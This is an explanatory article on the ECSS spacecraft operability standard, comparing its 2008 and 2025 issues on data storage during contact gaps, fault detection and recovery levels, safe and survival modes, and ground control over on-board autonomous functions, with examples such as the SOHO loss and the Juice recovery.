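The 2025 ECSS requirements are stricter than D1. A spacecraft must have enough storage for all engineering telemetry (data on its own functioning and health) over the whole autonomy period. It must also be able to store telemetry continuously in every mode, although engineering telemetry is enough in safe mode. A spacecraft that stored only event reports would fit the description of D1 but fail these requirements. One that met them but lacked enough memory for its science data would fall between D1 and D2.

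D1 fitted the 2008 requirements better. For a mission in continuous contact, ECSS asked for short-term storage of only a set number of recent packets (the units in which a spacecraft sends data), in case reports sent only once were lost. Missions with gaps in contact had to store all packets needed for monitoring and control for the length of the longest gap.

#### Getting the data back

The ground retrieves stored data by requesting the contents of a store, which the spacecraft then transmits. ECSS requires the spacecraft to keep recording during retrieval and to be able to send live and stored telemetry together. The ground must also be able to check that the data has arrived complete.

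The order of retrieval matters when a spacecraft has a lot of data to send. The ground can give one store priority over another, and the spacecraft can put the same packet in more than one store. A mission can therefore keep a second copy of its event reports in a small store and retrieve that copy first. Operators normally need data on anomalies sooner than routine status, which is also the reason ISO gives for setting different retrieval delays.

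Stored data becomes valuable when something fails, so it must also survive the failure. ECSS requires the spacecraft to preserve telemetry when it enters safe mode and when the software that manages the storage restarts. It allows exceptions for a complete loss of power and for a failure of the memory itself.

A store can still fill up. In 2008, ECSS described circular stores, which overwrite their oldest data when full, and linear stores, which stop recording. If a fault begins on day 2 of a 30-day silence and the store holds 20 days of data, a circular store keeps days 11 to 30 and loses the start of the fault, while a linear store keeps days 1 to 20 and loses days 21 to 30. A separate store for event reports avoids the problem and needs little space, because the reports are small.

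### A sizing example

The memory needed is the data rate multiplied by the time. Suppose the Mars orbiter generates engineering telemetry at 10 kilobits per second and science data at an average of 500 kilobits per second. With 86,400 seconds in a day, these rates give the following illustrative totals in gigabits (Gbit).

| Data | Per day | 10 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering telemetry | 0.864 | 8.64 | 25.9 |
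| Science data | 43.2 | 432 | 1,296 |
| Total | 44.1 | 441 | 1,322 |

Thirty days of engineering telemetry take up about 3.2 gigabytes, and the science data take up 50 times as much. Compression would reduce these totals, and ECSS requires projects to document how well the compression performs so that ground operators can predict the data volume.

The orbiter then has to send the data to Earth. Suppose it has one eight-hour pass a day and a 2 Mbit/s link. ECSS tells planners to subtract a set time from each pass when they calculate how much data will come down. If that time is half an hour, the orbiter can send 54 Gbit a day.

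Sending the engineering telemetry from a 30-day silence would take 3.6 hours, so operators could have all of it after the first pass. ECSS requires the spacecraft to be able to send, in every pass of the normal operations plan, all the engineering telemetry it has stored since the previous pass.

The science data takes far longer to clear because the orbiter still produces 44.1 Gbit a day, which leaves only 9.9 Gbit of daily capacity for the backlog. Clearing all the data from a 10-day silence would take about 44 days, and from a 30-day silence about 133 days.

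After a gap in contact, the memory has less room for another until the spacecraft has sent down the stored data. Operators can empty the memory before a predictable gap, such as a conjunction, but not before an unexpected station failure. Memory sized for exactly 30 days therefore covers a 30-day gap only if it starts empty. For data used in monitoring and control, ISO requires a margin beyond the longest gap in contact, typically one orbit for a spacecraft in low Earth orbit.

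If the orbiter comes out of conjunction in safe mode, its link may be much slower. At 1 kilobit per second, 30 days of engineering telemetry would take 300 days of continuous transmission, while 10,000 event reports of 100 bytes each (8 megabits) would take a little over two hours. Under ECSS, missions set a maximum time for returning the log of critical events in safe mode.

### How independent of the ground is a D2 spacecraft?

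ECSS describes a D2 spacecraft as "independent from the availability of the ground segment", but this can be true only until its memory is full. In the sizing example, the orbiter would fill 300 Gbit of science storage in about 7 days. For the remaining 23 days of its NOM_OPS_PER, it would have to overwrite old observations, discard new ones or stop observing.

The orbiter may still meet its NOM_OPS_PER of 30 days, because ECSS notes that this period is independent of the maximum storage capacity for science data. It can keep pointing correctly, charging its batteries and running its schedule after the science store is full. A 30-day operating period therefore doesn't guarantee 30 days of science data.

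The next ECSS requirement is that on-board functions be capable of "all operations to store mission products" for the same NOM_OPS_PER. This probably means that the functions that record and manage data must keep working for 30 days without help, whatever the size of the memory. Read strictly, it could also mean enough memory for 30 days of science, which would make the note pointless. A customer and a supplier could easily disagree, since the difference here is between 300 and 1,296 Gbit.

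Under the 2008 text, a mission could use the constant AUT_DUR_DATA to specify how long science storage must last. The 2025 text has no separate constant for this, so a project that specifies D2 should add one and state the data rate it assumes.

A large memory also doesn't help a spacecraft decide what to do. A spacecraft at E1 and D2 could keep every observation from a month without contact, but it would make few, because nobody could send it commands. The planner on a spacecraft at E4 with a small memory can go on finding worthwhile targets, but once the memory is full, each new image has to replace an old one. The planner could at least compare their values and keep the better image, whereas a simple circular store would always delete the older one.

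## What may a spacecraft do on its own after a fault?

A spacecraft that has to operate alone for 30 days may develop a fault, and a stored schedule can't fix it. ECSS deals with faults through failure detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR). Detection means finding and reporting a failure. Isolation means stopping the failure from spreading or doing more damage. Recovery, which a spacecraft does by itself only in some cases, means restoring the lost function so that the mission can continue.

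### How FDIR works

To detect faults, on-board software mostly compares readings with limits, as in the cloud example. ECSS requires the detection functions to be independent of the functions that normally control the spacecraft. For example, if the spacecraft steers by one sensor, the fault check can use a different one. If both used the same sensor and it broke, the check would receive the same wrong reading and miss the fault. Each anomaly report must identify the anomaly, give its time and include the data that led to its detection.

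How the spacecraft isolates a failure depends on whether the failure threatens the rest of the spacecraft. If a failed heater is draining the power that everything else needs, the spacecraft must switch it off. If the rest of the spacecraft isn't at risk, ECSS requires milder steps before the spacecraft takes the failed unit out of use. It can repeat the command, read back the unit's status, try a backup, or wait a while.

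ECSS also requires the spacecraft to handle each failure at the lowest possible level and to pass upward whatever that level can't handle. If a message gets lost on the data bus (the shared line that connects on-board units), the response might go through these steps:

1. The bus controller sends the message again.
2. If several retries fail, the subsystem's software switches to a backup unit.
3. If the backup doesn't work either, system-level software puts the whole spacecraft into a safe configuration.
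4. The ground, which ECSS calls the highest instance, works out what happened and repairs it.

Responses at the lower levels are fast and barely disturb the mission, but they are based on little information. A bus controller can detect that a message failed, but it can't determine whether the cable, the unit or the power supply caused the failure. The higher levels can compare more evidence, but their responses interrupt more of the mission.

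FDIR software can also fail. In 2008, ECSS required an independent fallback in case it did, such as a watchdog timer, which restarts a computer when its software stops responding. The 2025 section on fault management omits this requirement.

### F1 and F2 in the 2008 standard

At F1, the spacecraft reports the anomaly, reconfigures itself to isolate the failed equipment, and enters a safe state. At F2, it also returns to a normal configuration and resumes operations and data production. The level also determines which requirements apply.

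| 2008 requirements | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|
| General FDIR rules, detection and isolation | Apply | Apply |
| Failure recovery | Don't apply | Apply |
| Reaching a safe state, and when to enter survival mode | Apply | Apply, because F2 includes F1 |
| Returning to normal operations | Don't apply | Apply |

The section specific to F2 had only two requirements. The spacecraft had to restore the failed function within a time set by the mission, and it had to set up a fully operational configuration by itself.

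### One fault under F1 and F2

The satellite that photographed the volcano takes 60 pictures a day. Suppose it steers by a star tracker, a camera that works out which way the satellite is pointing from the pattern of stars. Star tracker A is in use, and star tracker B is an identical backup that is switched off. The satellite also has gyroscopes, which measure how fast it is turning, and simple sensors that find the Sun. (The figures are again made up.)

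At 20:00 on Friday, star tracker A starts giving wrong readings. The fault check compares them with the gyroscope readings and finds a mismatch three times in a row. The software restarts the star tracker, but the mismatch returns, so the software switches the tracker off. Up to this point, the response is the same at levels F1 and F2.

At F1, the satellite stops its schedule, switches off the camera, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits. Operators see the report at 08:00 on Saturday. They take six hours to diagnose the fault and four more to switch to star tracker B and load a new plan.

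At F2, the satellite switches on star tracker B, waits a few minutes for it to identify the stars, and resumes the schedule without help from the operators, who read about the fault and recovery the next morning.

| | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the replacement | Operators | On-board software |
| Back at work | Saturday, 18:00 | Friday, 20:10 |
| Time lost | 22 hours | 10 minutes |
| Pictures lost | About 55 | Probably one at most |

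#### When the diagnosis is wrong

The check shows only that the star tracker and the gyroscopes disagree. If the gyroscopes are at fault, the satellite has switched off a healthy star tracker at either level.

At F1, this mistake does little harm. The satellite waits in a safe state that depends only on the Sun sensors, so the operators have time to compare all the readings. They find the faulty gyroscopes and switch star tracker A back on. The satellite loses about a day of pictures, as before.

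At F2, the satellite switches to star tracker B, which is also healthy, and the mismatch continues. Well-designed software stops there and puts the satellite into a safe state, so the outcome is much the same as at F1. But if the designers set the check to turn off after one recovery, the satellite would go back to work with faulty gyroscopes. It might take blurred pictures all night or destroy the camera by pointing it at the Sun.

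How reliable the diagnosis must be depends on how many pictures a wrong one would lose. Let *p* be the probability that an F2 recovery is based on a wrong diagnosis, and let *L* be the number of pictures lost when that happens. F1 loses 55 pictures whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. F2 loses one picture if the diagnosis is right, so its average loss is (1 − *p*) + *pL*. F2 therefore loses fewer pictures than F1 on average when *p* is below 54/(*L* − 1).

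If a wrong diagnosis loses 600 pictures, or ten days' worth, F2 is better if fewer than about 9% of diagnoses are wrong. If it destroys the camera with five years of the mission left, 109,500 pictures are lost, and F2 is better only if fewer than about one diagnosis in 2,000 is wrong. A higher risk might still be acceptable for a probe that flies past its target only once, because it could miss the whole encounter during 22 hours in a safe state.

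More evidence makes a wrong diagnosis less likely. A third source, such as star tracker B, could show which of the other two is wrong, provided its readings don't depend on either of them. In 2008, ECSS required any detection function that combined several inputs to take them from independent sources. The 2025 section on fault detection no longer includes this requirement, but ECSS now requires at least two independent measurements of the state of every mission-critical function, which can reveal a disagreement but not always show which one is wrong.

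ISO is also drafting a standard on this subject, *Design and verification requirements for fault diagnosability and reconfigurability of spacecraft* (2026), which was open for comment in Germany until 6 July 2026.

#### Where the two levels overlapped

The boundary between F1 and F2 was less clear in the 2008 text than in this example. The general rules applied to both F1 and F2, and one required the spacecraft to "detect, isolate and recover" failures at the lowest possible level. The isolation rules also applied to both and listed switching to backup equipment as a possible step. An F1 satellite could therefore have switched to star tracker B as part of isolating the fault.

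One way to reconcile this is to treat F1 and F2 as describing what happens after a failure serious enough to interrupt the mission. Small repairs, such as resending a message, would then belong to both levels. ECSS didn't say how serious a failure had to be, so a customer and a supplier could disagree about whether a spacecraft that switched units automatically was F1 or F2.

### What replaced the fault levels in 2025

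The 2008 version of the standard required a detected anomaly to trigger autonomous recovery actions "consistent with the specific mission needs", but only at fault level F2. The 2025 revision keeps this requirement but has no fault levels, so it applies to every spacecraft.

That looks stricter, but the phrase about mission needs lets a mission decide that it needs only a safe configuration after most failures. ECSS also removed both requirements specific to F2, so the standard no longer has a general rule that a spacecraft must return to full operation by itself, or a time limit for doing so.

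Part of F2 remains in the requirement to continue normal operations without contact for NOM_OPS_PER. ECSS now says that this includes "failures covered by fail-operational autonomy". A fail-operational spacecraft keeps working after a failure instead of stopping to protect itself, as a fail-safe one does. The standard's own list of definitions doesn't include the term, and ECSS doesn't say which failures must be covered.

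Each mission therefore has to decide, for each failure, whether the spacecraft should carry on or stop. It might require the satellite to carry on after losing a star tracker but to stop after a serious power fault. This is probably closer to how engineers design spacecraft than a single label for the whole vehicle, since the right response to one failure can be wrong for another. But a customer can no longer ask for "F2" and rely on the standard for its meaning. The contract must list the failures that the spacecraft has to survive without stopping, and the maximum interruption for each.

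### Safe mode and survival mode

The 2025 text says much more than the 2008 text about what happens when a spacecraft does stop. It describes two protective modes.

| | Safe mode | Survival mode |
|---|---|---|
| When the spacecraft uses it | A critical function of the whole spacecraft is affected | The spacecraft can't reach a stable safe mode |
| Contact with the ground | Always available | May come and go, or carry no telemetry |
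| Control of pointing | Good enough to keep contact | May be limited |
| Way out | The ground starts the recovery | The spacecraft keeps trying to reach safe mode, unless the ground has disabled this |

"Survival mode" changed meaning between the 2008 and 2025 issues. In 2008, it meant any configuration in which a spacecraft could remain safely for a set period without support from the ground. In the 2025 issue, the closest match is "safe mode", and "survival mode" means the fallback below it.

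#### Getting into safe mode

Safe mode must work from any starting condition, even if the satellite is tumbling or its computer has just restarted. ECSS therefore doesn't allow the switch to safe mode to depend on values left over from the previous mode, because one of them could have caused the failure. The spacecraft may still use some saved information, such as which units are in use and where the Earth is, because a distant probe needs this information to point its antenna.

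Once the change to safe mode starts, only high-priority commands that go directly to the hardware may interrupt it. The spacecraft must also protect its instruments, for example by folding them away, and start transmitting within a time set by the mission. Its telemetry must include the reason for entering safe mode. FDIR stays active in safe mode, so the spacecraft can respond to another failure while it waits, for at least SAFE_TIME.

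ECSS requires contact to be permanently available in safe mode. A satellite in low orbit is out of view of its ground stations most of the time, so this presumably means that its radio and antennas must always be ready when a station is in view.

Stopping after a fault is sometimes riskier than continuing. A probe arriving at a planet may have one chance to fire its engine and enter orbit, and if it goes into safe mode halfway through the burn, it could fly past. Under ECSS, no normal operation, including a critical one, may require switching safe mode off. The designers must therefore make the burn compatible with safe mode, or the project must tailor the requirement.

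#### Getting out again

ECSS requires the ground to control recovery from safe mode. The operators isolate any suspect unit and then start the return to normal operations, which the spacecraft must complete without further help. The operators must be able to do all this within a set time, even at the lowest safe-mode data rate.

ECSS gives no reason for involving the ground here, but a plausible one is to keep the spacecraft from entering safe mode over and over. The spacecraft enters safe mode because its lower levels of FDIR couldn't deal with the problem, so it could run into the same fault again if it went back to normal operations by itself. The 2008 text had the same rule for what it called survival mode.

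Survival mode is for worse situations. ECSS's examples are a solar flare that stops the star trackers from working, corrupted data on the positions of planets or other bodies, and several failures at once. The spacecraft may be unable to hold a steady direction, and the ground may receive only a radio signal with no data in it. ECSS warns that recovery can then be extremely complex.

Here the spacecraft may do more on its own. If the flare ends and the star trackers work again, it can move from survival mode to safe mode without waiting for a command. It still needs the ground to move it from safe mode to normal operations.

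### Rules against harmful automatic reactions

An automatic reaction to a fault that doesn't exist can do more harm than a real fault. In the 2025 revision, ECSS added several rules to prevent this.

#### False alarms

FDIR must not react to a single sample of a parameter, but must use several consecutive samples or readings from more than one source. If a sensor is checked once a second and gives a stray reading once in every 10,000 samples, reacting to single samples would cause eight or nine false alarms a day. Waiting for three bad readings in a row would delay the reaction by two seconds, but would reduce false alarms to about one in 32,000 years if the stray readings are independent of each other.

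Stray readings often aren't independent, though. If the Sun shines into a star tracker, every reading may be bad for several minutes, so waiting for three in a row won't help. A second sensor that the Sun doesn't affect would be more useful.

ECSS also requires limits that avoid false triggers without compromising safety. If a battery normally stays between 10 and 25 °C and suffers damage at 45 °C, a limit of around 35 °C leaves a margin on both sides. A limit of 26 °C would cause constant alarms, and one of 44 °C would leave almost no time to act.

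The software must also ignore readings that are no longer valid. After the satellite switches off star tracker A, the tracker's last reading may remain in memory, and a check that still compared it with the gyroscopes would find a growing mismatch. Similarly, tests on a backup unit that isn't controlling anything must not trigger a fault response.

#### Several reactions at once

ECSS requires that one detected failure trigger only one check. Without this rule, a failed star tracker could trigger both a check on the star tracker, which would switch to the backup, and a check on the satellite's pointing, which would put the whole satellite into safe mode.

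Recoveries can also conflict with each other or with the plan. ECSS requires designers to identify and manage these conflicts, and suggests that the spacecraft may need to suspend its schedule and its control procedures during a recovery.

#### Switching back and forth

ECSS now requires fault management to avoid switching endlessly between redundant units. For example, if both star trackers use the same damaged cable, the satellite switches from A to B, detects that B doesn't work either, and switches back to A. Without a rule to stop it, it could continue until ground controllers intervened or the battery ran down.

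Under a related rule, the spacecraft may not switch locally to a unit suspected of having failed. ECSS requires the spacecraft to keep a record of which units are available and which have failed. Once the record shows that star tracker A has failed, the software that manages the star trackers can't select it again.

ECSS allows an exception at the system level, where a restart of the whole spacecraft may bring a suspect unit back into use. This matters when the diagnosis was wrong. In the example with the faulty gyroscopes, the satellite could mark two healthy star trackers as failed. A ban at every level would then keep it from using either until the ground corrected the record.

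#### A predictable result

The final configuration after FDIR responds to a failure must be deterministic, meaning the same trigger under the same conditions always leads to the same result. Operators who have lost contact can then work out which units should be on, and they can test the response before launch.

This rule also limits how an E4 planner could respond to faults. During normal operations, the planner may choose any plan that meets its goals. It could design its own recovery from a fault and still comply with the rule if the same inputs always produced the same configuration. But if those inputs included the battery charge, the remaining targets and dozens of other values, operators would struggle to predict the configuration, and the rule would lose much of its value.

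#### Overreacting to a small fault

In 2008, ECSS recommended that FDIR not be "overly cautious". For example, if one instrument has a fault, FDIR shouldn't switch off all the instruments or send the spacecraft into a safe mode. ECSS dropped this recommendation in 2025 but kept a firm rule with a similar purpose, that the spacecraft may enter safe or survival mode only if the fault affects a critical function of the whole system.

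The spacecraft must also enter a safe state if any hazard affects the health of an instrument. This requirement is compatible with the previous one because a "safe state" can apply to a single instrument or subsystem. For example, if the camera overheats, the satellite can switch it off and keep the radar working.

### Why ECSS removed the levels

Neither ECSS nor the working group seems to have published a reason for dropping F1 and F2. The fault levels don't appear in the change log of the 2025 revision.

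The draft released for public review in 2024 no longer included the levels. ECSS's *Public Review* (2024) provided it as a clean PDF and as a Word file with the changes marked. In the marked-up file, ECSS (2024) replaced "in the case of F2, see below" with "in some cases", without explaining why. The draft's section for listing the main changes contains only placeholder text.

An earlier set of ESA slides, Accomazzo's *ECSS Operability Standard and Generic OIRD*, doesn't help much either, because it doesn't mention the fault levels. The slides describe the changes to the standard as "not disruptive", aimed mainly at matching other standards and covering newer subjects such as files. They give the end of 2017 as the target for finishing the review, but the revision came out eight years after that, so the decision to remove the fault levels may have come after the slides.

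Two possible reasons, both guesses, are the overlap between F1 and F2 and the need to treat different failures differently. More guidance may come from a separate European handbook on FDIR. ESA's *FDIR in Europe* describes plans to update the handbook's 2019 edition, align it with ECSS standards, and cover highly autonomous missions and the use of AI.

### F1 and F2 in the European norm

ECSS (2025) states that the revision cancels and replaces the 2008 issue. But the European norm EN 16603-70-11:2015 is a separate publication based on the 2008 text, and DIN, the German standards body, still lists its edition of the 2008 text as current.

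The standard almost certainly still has the two fault levels, F1 and F2, that the 2008 issue defined in its section on fault management. The contents page of the German edition lists three tables of autonomy levels, and the third is in that section.

A project's requirements can therefore depend on which document its contract cites. A supplier can offer an F1 spacecraft under the European norm without meeting the failure recovery requirements, but the current ECSS standard applies them to every spacecraft unless the project tailors them out. A contract that uses the term "F1" or "F2" should name the 2008 issue or the European norm, because the current ECSS standard doesn't define either level.

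## What control does the ground keep at every level?

The ground has the same authority over an E4 spacecraft as over an E1 spacecraft, because none of the rules on ground control depends on the execution level. Operators can therefore switch off an on-board planner, just as they can switch off a heater's thermostat. The spacecraft then works from a stored schedule or live telecommands, as it would at a lower level.

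### From overriding a function to switching it off

In 2008, ECSS required the ground to be capable of "overriding any on-board autonomous function", but didn't define overriding. Overriding could mean stopping the function, replacing its result, or sending a telecommand that takes priority over it. In 2025, ECSS replaced this with a requirement that the ground be able to enable and disable each autonomous function individually, whether it serves routine operations or fault management. The new requirement is narrower but easier to test, because an engineer can send the disable command and check that the function stops. For fault management, the only exception is passive hardware such as a fuse.

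Other 2025 requirements cover much of what "overriding" might have meant. The ground must be able to command every device individually, reverse the spacecraft's choice between main and backup units, and correct the spacecraft's record of which units have failed. It can also replace some values that the attitude control software calculates, such as a gyroscope's drift. The ground's value then stays in use until operators re-enable the automatic calculation.

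Operators still have no general right to change a function's result while leaving the function on. If a planner puts a radar image in the on-board schedule, operators can delete the entry, but no rule stops the planner from adding it again. A project that wants operators to be able to veto single activities has to specify that itself.

### Why a disabled function stays disabled

In normal modes, a function that the ground has disabled must stay off until the ground re-enables it. ECSS adds that a routine change of mode must not switch it back on.

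Suppose the cloud sensor on the volcano satellite is dirty and always reports 90% cloud. At 09:00, operators disable the rule that replaces the photograph with a radar image. At 09:40 the satellite switches to data-sending mode, and at 10:05 it returns to imaging mode. If each mode loaded its own default settings, the rule would be active again at 10:05, and the satellite would cancel the 10:14 photograph. Operators would have to check the rule after every mode change, including those that happen while the satellite is out of contact.

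The requirement doesn't apply to safe mode. For a function used in both normal and safe modes, the ground must have a separate switch for each mode. Operators can then turn off a troublesome check in normal mode and leave it on in safe mode.

### What operators can see

Operators need to know what a function is doing before they decide whether to switch it off. ECSS requires that they can read any parameter an autonomous function uses, including inputs, outputs, thresholds and the internal variables of control procedures. They must also be able to use telecommands to change the parameters for autonomous operations, without patching the software.

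On the volcano satellite, these parameters include the 60% cloud limit and the 70% battery threshold. For an E4 planner, they would presumably include the value of each target and the radar's expected energy use. Engineers could run a copy of the planner on the ground with the same inputs to find out why the onboard planner dropped the coast. The onboard planner doesn't have to record its reasons or the plans it rejected.

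The spacecraft must report every autonomous action "of operational significance", which means any action that changes the on-board configuration or requires the ground to intervene. It must also report when a command generated on board fails. Operators can turn off reports that their own telecommands succeeded, but not reports of failures.

In 2008, ECSS also required an event report each time an event-action rule triggered an action. The tailoring guide warned that without one, the ground might interfere by mistake. For example, operators who found the radar unexpectedly on might assume a fault and switch it off in the middle of an image. The 2025 event-action requirements no longer include this report. The general rule still covers the radar, because switching it on changes the configuration, but a smaller action, such as repeating a measurement, could go unreported.

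### When commands conflict

The ECSS rule on conflicts between autonomous actions and scheduled telecommands doesn't specify which should take priority. It also doesn't cover telecommands that operators send live.

Suppose operators switch the radar off because it is overheating. Four minutes later, the satellite detects cloud, and the control procedure switches the radar on again. Both commands are valid, and the later one takes effect. The operators should have disabled the rule before switching off the radar.

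The ground must always be able to command the spacecraft, however busy the spacecraft is. For example, the spacecraft must not reject a telecommand that edits the schedule just because the schedule is releasing commands at that moment.

ECSS requires the ground to authorise one automatic function in advance. Many spacecraft turn by speeding up or slowing down heavy spinning wheels. The wheels gradually approach their maximum speed, and the spacecraft has to fire its thrusters while it slows them down. It may do this automatically only "if authorised by ground". Operators can also command the procedure directly, for example before a long observation that an automatic firing would spoil.

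### Forcing a forbidden mode change

On-board software must block any mode change that the spacecraft isn't designed for or whose preconditions aren't met, but the ground must be able to force such a change. ECSS gives the example of passivation at the end of a mission, when operators remove stored energy, such as fuel and battery charge, so that the abandoned spacecraft can't explode. When operators force a forbidden change, the spacecraft's safety requirements no longer apply, so the operators take on the risk.

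Control procedures and event-action rules may also be able to force a forbidden change, because the standard, read literally, lets them issue the command that does so. A project that wants to reserve this command for operators has to specify that.

Operators may switch off the spacecraft's fault protection (FDIR), but ECSS forbids any autonomous reconfiguration that leaves it disabled, except in a last fallback mode after several reconfigurations.

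### Protection against the ground's own mistakes

Because operators have such broad powers, a mistake by one of them can end a mission. One safeguard is to arm and fire mission-critical functions in separate steps. In 2008, ECSS also required the spacecraft to hold most critical configuration changes in a buffer so that operators could inspect the new settings before applying them. The 2025 text keeps this check only for critical data loaded into hardware registers. It adds protection against accidental changes to fault-management settings, such as requiring operators to unlock them first.

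Automatic entry into safe mode is on by default. The ground can disable it, which ECSS calls a "critical last-resort activity", but the spacecraft must guard against accidental disabling. Requiring two telecommands, one to unlock and one to disable, would be enough. Regular telemetry must always show whether automatic entry is on, so a new shift of operators can see whether the previous shift left it disabled.

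Missions sometimes suppress a single trigger instead. In February 2007, ESA's comet probe Rosetta spent 24 minutes in Mars's shadow during a flyby. Its flight director recalled in the space magazine ROOM (2016) that the team had configured the software so that losing sight of the Sun wouldn't trigger survival mode. It isn't clear whether suppressing one trigger would break the 2025 rule against normal operations that need safe mode switched off, so a project planning a similar flyby should agree on an interpretation with its customer.

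The ban on interrupting a transition to safe mode also applies to operators, because a half-finished transition could leave the spacecraft with its instruments exposed and its antenna pointing away from the Earth. High-priority commands are exempt, and they travel as electrical pulses, so they still work if the on-board software has crashed.

No telecommand may cause the spacecraft to permanently lose the ability to receive telecommands. At least two receivers, connected to different antennas, must be active at all times.

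#### How operators lost SOHO

These protections work better against slips than against bad decisions. In June 1998, operators lost contact with SOHO, a solar observatory run by NASA and ESA. The inquiry by NASA/ESA (1998) found nothing wrong with the spacecraft and blamed the loss of contact on a series of errors made on the ground.

SOHO had three gyroscopes to measure its roll. To reduce wear, operators had stopped gyroscope A, which safe mode needed. An on-board function could restart it whenever safe mode began, but a modified command sequence had left that function disabled. The problem then developed over one night (times are US Eastern).

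| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19:16 | Gyroscope B, left on the wrong setting, showed 20 times the true roll rate and triggered safe mode |
| Soon after | Operators corrected B and began the recovery without noticing that A had stopped |
| 22:35 | Thrusters, relying on A, had made SOHO roll; B detected the roll and triggered safe mode again |
| Soon after | Operators saw that A and B disagreed, decided that B was faulty and switched it off |
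| 00:38 | The growing roll tilted SOHO away from the Sun and triggered safe mode a third time |
| 00:43 | Telemetry stopped |

SOHO's safe mode was designed to last at least 48 hours, so the operators had time to check gyroscope A, but they started each recovery almost immediately.

Safe mode must now work from any starting condition, including a stopped gyroscope, which addresses the first error. A two-step command wouldn't have kept gyroscope B on, because the operators meant to switch it off and would have sent both steps.

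### The no-command timer

If NO_TC_TIMEOUT runs out without a telecommand, the spacecraft starts an autonomous recovery to give control back to the ground. ECSS requires this recovery in clause 5.9.3f, in the section on radio equipment. The 2008 issue had no such timer.

The timer is useful because the spacecraft can't distinguish a broken receiver from a control centre that isn't sending anything. Suppose the timeout is 7 days and the radio locks up on 1 March, just after receiving a telecommand. The spacecraft then receives nothing the operators send. On 8 March the timer runs out, the spacecraft reconfigures its radio, and the operators can command it again. If the radio had been working all along, the recovery would have been unnecessary but probably harmless.

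A shorter timeout would end the lockout sooner, but operators would have to send telecommands more often to keep the timer from running out. The recovery can also reconfigure the whole spacecraft, not just the radio.

Some missions authenticate telecommands to check that they come from the real operators. If the spacecraft and the ground hold different keys, the spacecraft will reject every genuine telecommand, and restarting the radio won't help. ECSS notes that such missions may need to clear the authentication, which would restore the operators' access but could also make it easier for someone else to take control.

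### Where the ground's authority runs out

All of these powers depend on a telecommand arriving in time. If a spacecraft is 11 light-minutes from the Earth and an event-action rule starts a ten-minute thruster firing that the operators would have stopped, the firing will end before they can learn that it started.

| Time | On the spacecraft | On the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The firing starts | Nothing to see yet |
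| 12:10 | The firing ends | Nothing to see yet |
| 12:11 | | The report that the firing has started arrives |
| 12:16 | | Operators send commands to stop it and disable the rule |
| 12:27 | The commands arrive, 17 minutes after the firing ended | |
| 12:38 | | Confirmation arrives |

If the one-way delay is *d* and the operators take time *r* to decide, they can't stop any action that lasts less than 2*d* + *r*, which is 27 minutes here. Disabling the rule afterwards prevents a second firing but can't undo the first. For actions this short, operators have to disable the rule or tighten its threshold before the event can occur.

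A satellite near the Earth has almost no signal delay, but it may be out of contact. If its next pass is 90 minutes away, its operators have even less chance of stopping a ten-minute firing than the distant probe's operators do.

Losing contact altogether is worse, though operators can sometimes still send commands when they receive nothing back. ESA's Jupiter probe, Juice, was 11 light-minutes away when it fell silent on 16 July 2025 (ESA, *Juice team resolves anomaly on approach to Venus*, 2025). The team could wait 14 days for the next automatic reset or send commands "blind", hoping that a backup antenna would pick them up. They chose to send commands blind because waiting would have delayed preparations for a Venus flyby.

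A software timing error had left the amplifier for Juice's transmitter off, but the spacecraft was otherwise healthy and could still receive telecommands. Six attempts to turn an antenna towards the Earth failed, and each attempt took 22 minutes to show a result. After almost 20 hours, a command switched on the amplifier and the signal returned. Blind commands also brought Rosetta back to a stable safe mode in 2016, after a star tracker had hung, according to ESA.

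Automatic protection sometimes fails. In February 2026, Coronagraph, one of the two spacecraft in ESA's Proba-3 mission, lost its orientation and drifted away from its partner. It also failed to enter safe mode, and ESA needed weeks to restore contact, according to IET's *ESA regains contact with sun observing spacecraft after month long radio blackout*.

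## How does a mission choose its levels?

A project settles its autonomy levels early, because they determine which functions the spacecraft needs. The usual steps appear in ISO's *Unmanned spacecraft operability* (2002), the draft of ISO 14950:

1. Planners identify the constraints, such as the budget and limits on the design.
2. They write an operations concept, which describes how people will run the mission and includes the autonomy levels for routine operations and for faults.
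3. Engineers design the spacecraft to fit both.

The concept also determines how long the spacecraft must operate on its own. Planners decide early which detailed requirements apply, since some apply only at a certain autonomy level. They may revise both the concept and the list of requirements as the design develops.

In Europe the operations concept is a formal document, covered by a binding annex in the companion standard on ground systems and operations, *EN 16603-70:2015*. ESA then puts its operability requirements into the invitation to tender, the package on which companies bid. According to *Operability in the SAVOIR context*, an ESA document, the agency tailors these requirements separately for Earth observation, science and interplanetary missions.

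### What the choice depends on

ECSS requires designers to consider acceptable interruption, station coverage and unexpected loss of the ground. ISO adds the required availability of the mission's products, signal delay, predictable outages such as solar conjunctions, and maintenance on the ground. Neither standard links these factors to specific levels, so the second column below is an inference.

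| Factor | What it affects most |
|---|---|
| Acceptable interruption, availability of products | Whether the spacecraft may stop after a fault |
| Station coverage | Whether E1 is possible, and how much to store |
| Signal delay | Whether operators can respond to events in time |
| Conjunctions, maintenance, unexpected loss of the ground | Durations and storage |

Neither list includes how predictable the targets are, although this often determines the choice between E2 and E3. A stored plan works well for a coastline but badly for an eruption. The workshop slides in ESA's *Autonomy and Operation* (2018) do give faster reaction as a reason for more autonomy, along with jammed communications and lower operating costs.

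### Development cost against operating cost

ECSS says that better operability "can" increase development costs but "certainly" decreases operations and maintenance costs. ISO expects these savings only "in general".

ISO also applies the trade-off to individual functions. Putting most functions on board usually reduces the cost and risk of operating the mission, while putting them on the ground usually reduces the cost and risk of developing it. Repetitive work can be more efficient on board. Ground systems have fewer limits on mass and power and are easier to change, so a function that will probably need changes may be better placed on the ground.

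Suppose an event-based function costs €3 million to develop and test, and saves €0.8 million a year in staff costs. It would pay for itself after three years and nine months, so it suits a ten-year mission but not a two-year one.

Short missions may still want autonomy. In ESA's *Call for a Medium-Size and a Fast Mission Opportunity* (2021), the smaller "fast" mission could cost ESA at most €175 million and would typically do science for less than two years. To keep operating costs down, ESA told proposers to favour on-board autonomy over commanding manoeuvres from the ground. It also planned to reuse an existing spacecraft design where possible. A mission this short would gain most from functions already in that design, since it would not have to pay to develop them.

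### The 2008 tailoring guide

A project that drops a requirement to save money needs to know the consequences. For each requirement, the guide in the 2008 issue listed whether dropping it could require extra functions on the ground, endanger the spacecraft, degrade the mission or make operations less efficient, with comments on some entries.

| Requirement dropped | Consequence in the guide |
|---|---|
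| Autonomy functions that suit the mission's constraints | The ground must be highly available, with substantial backup |
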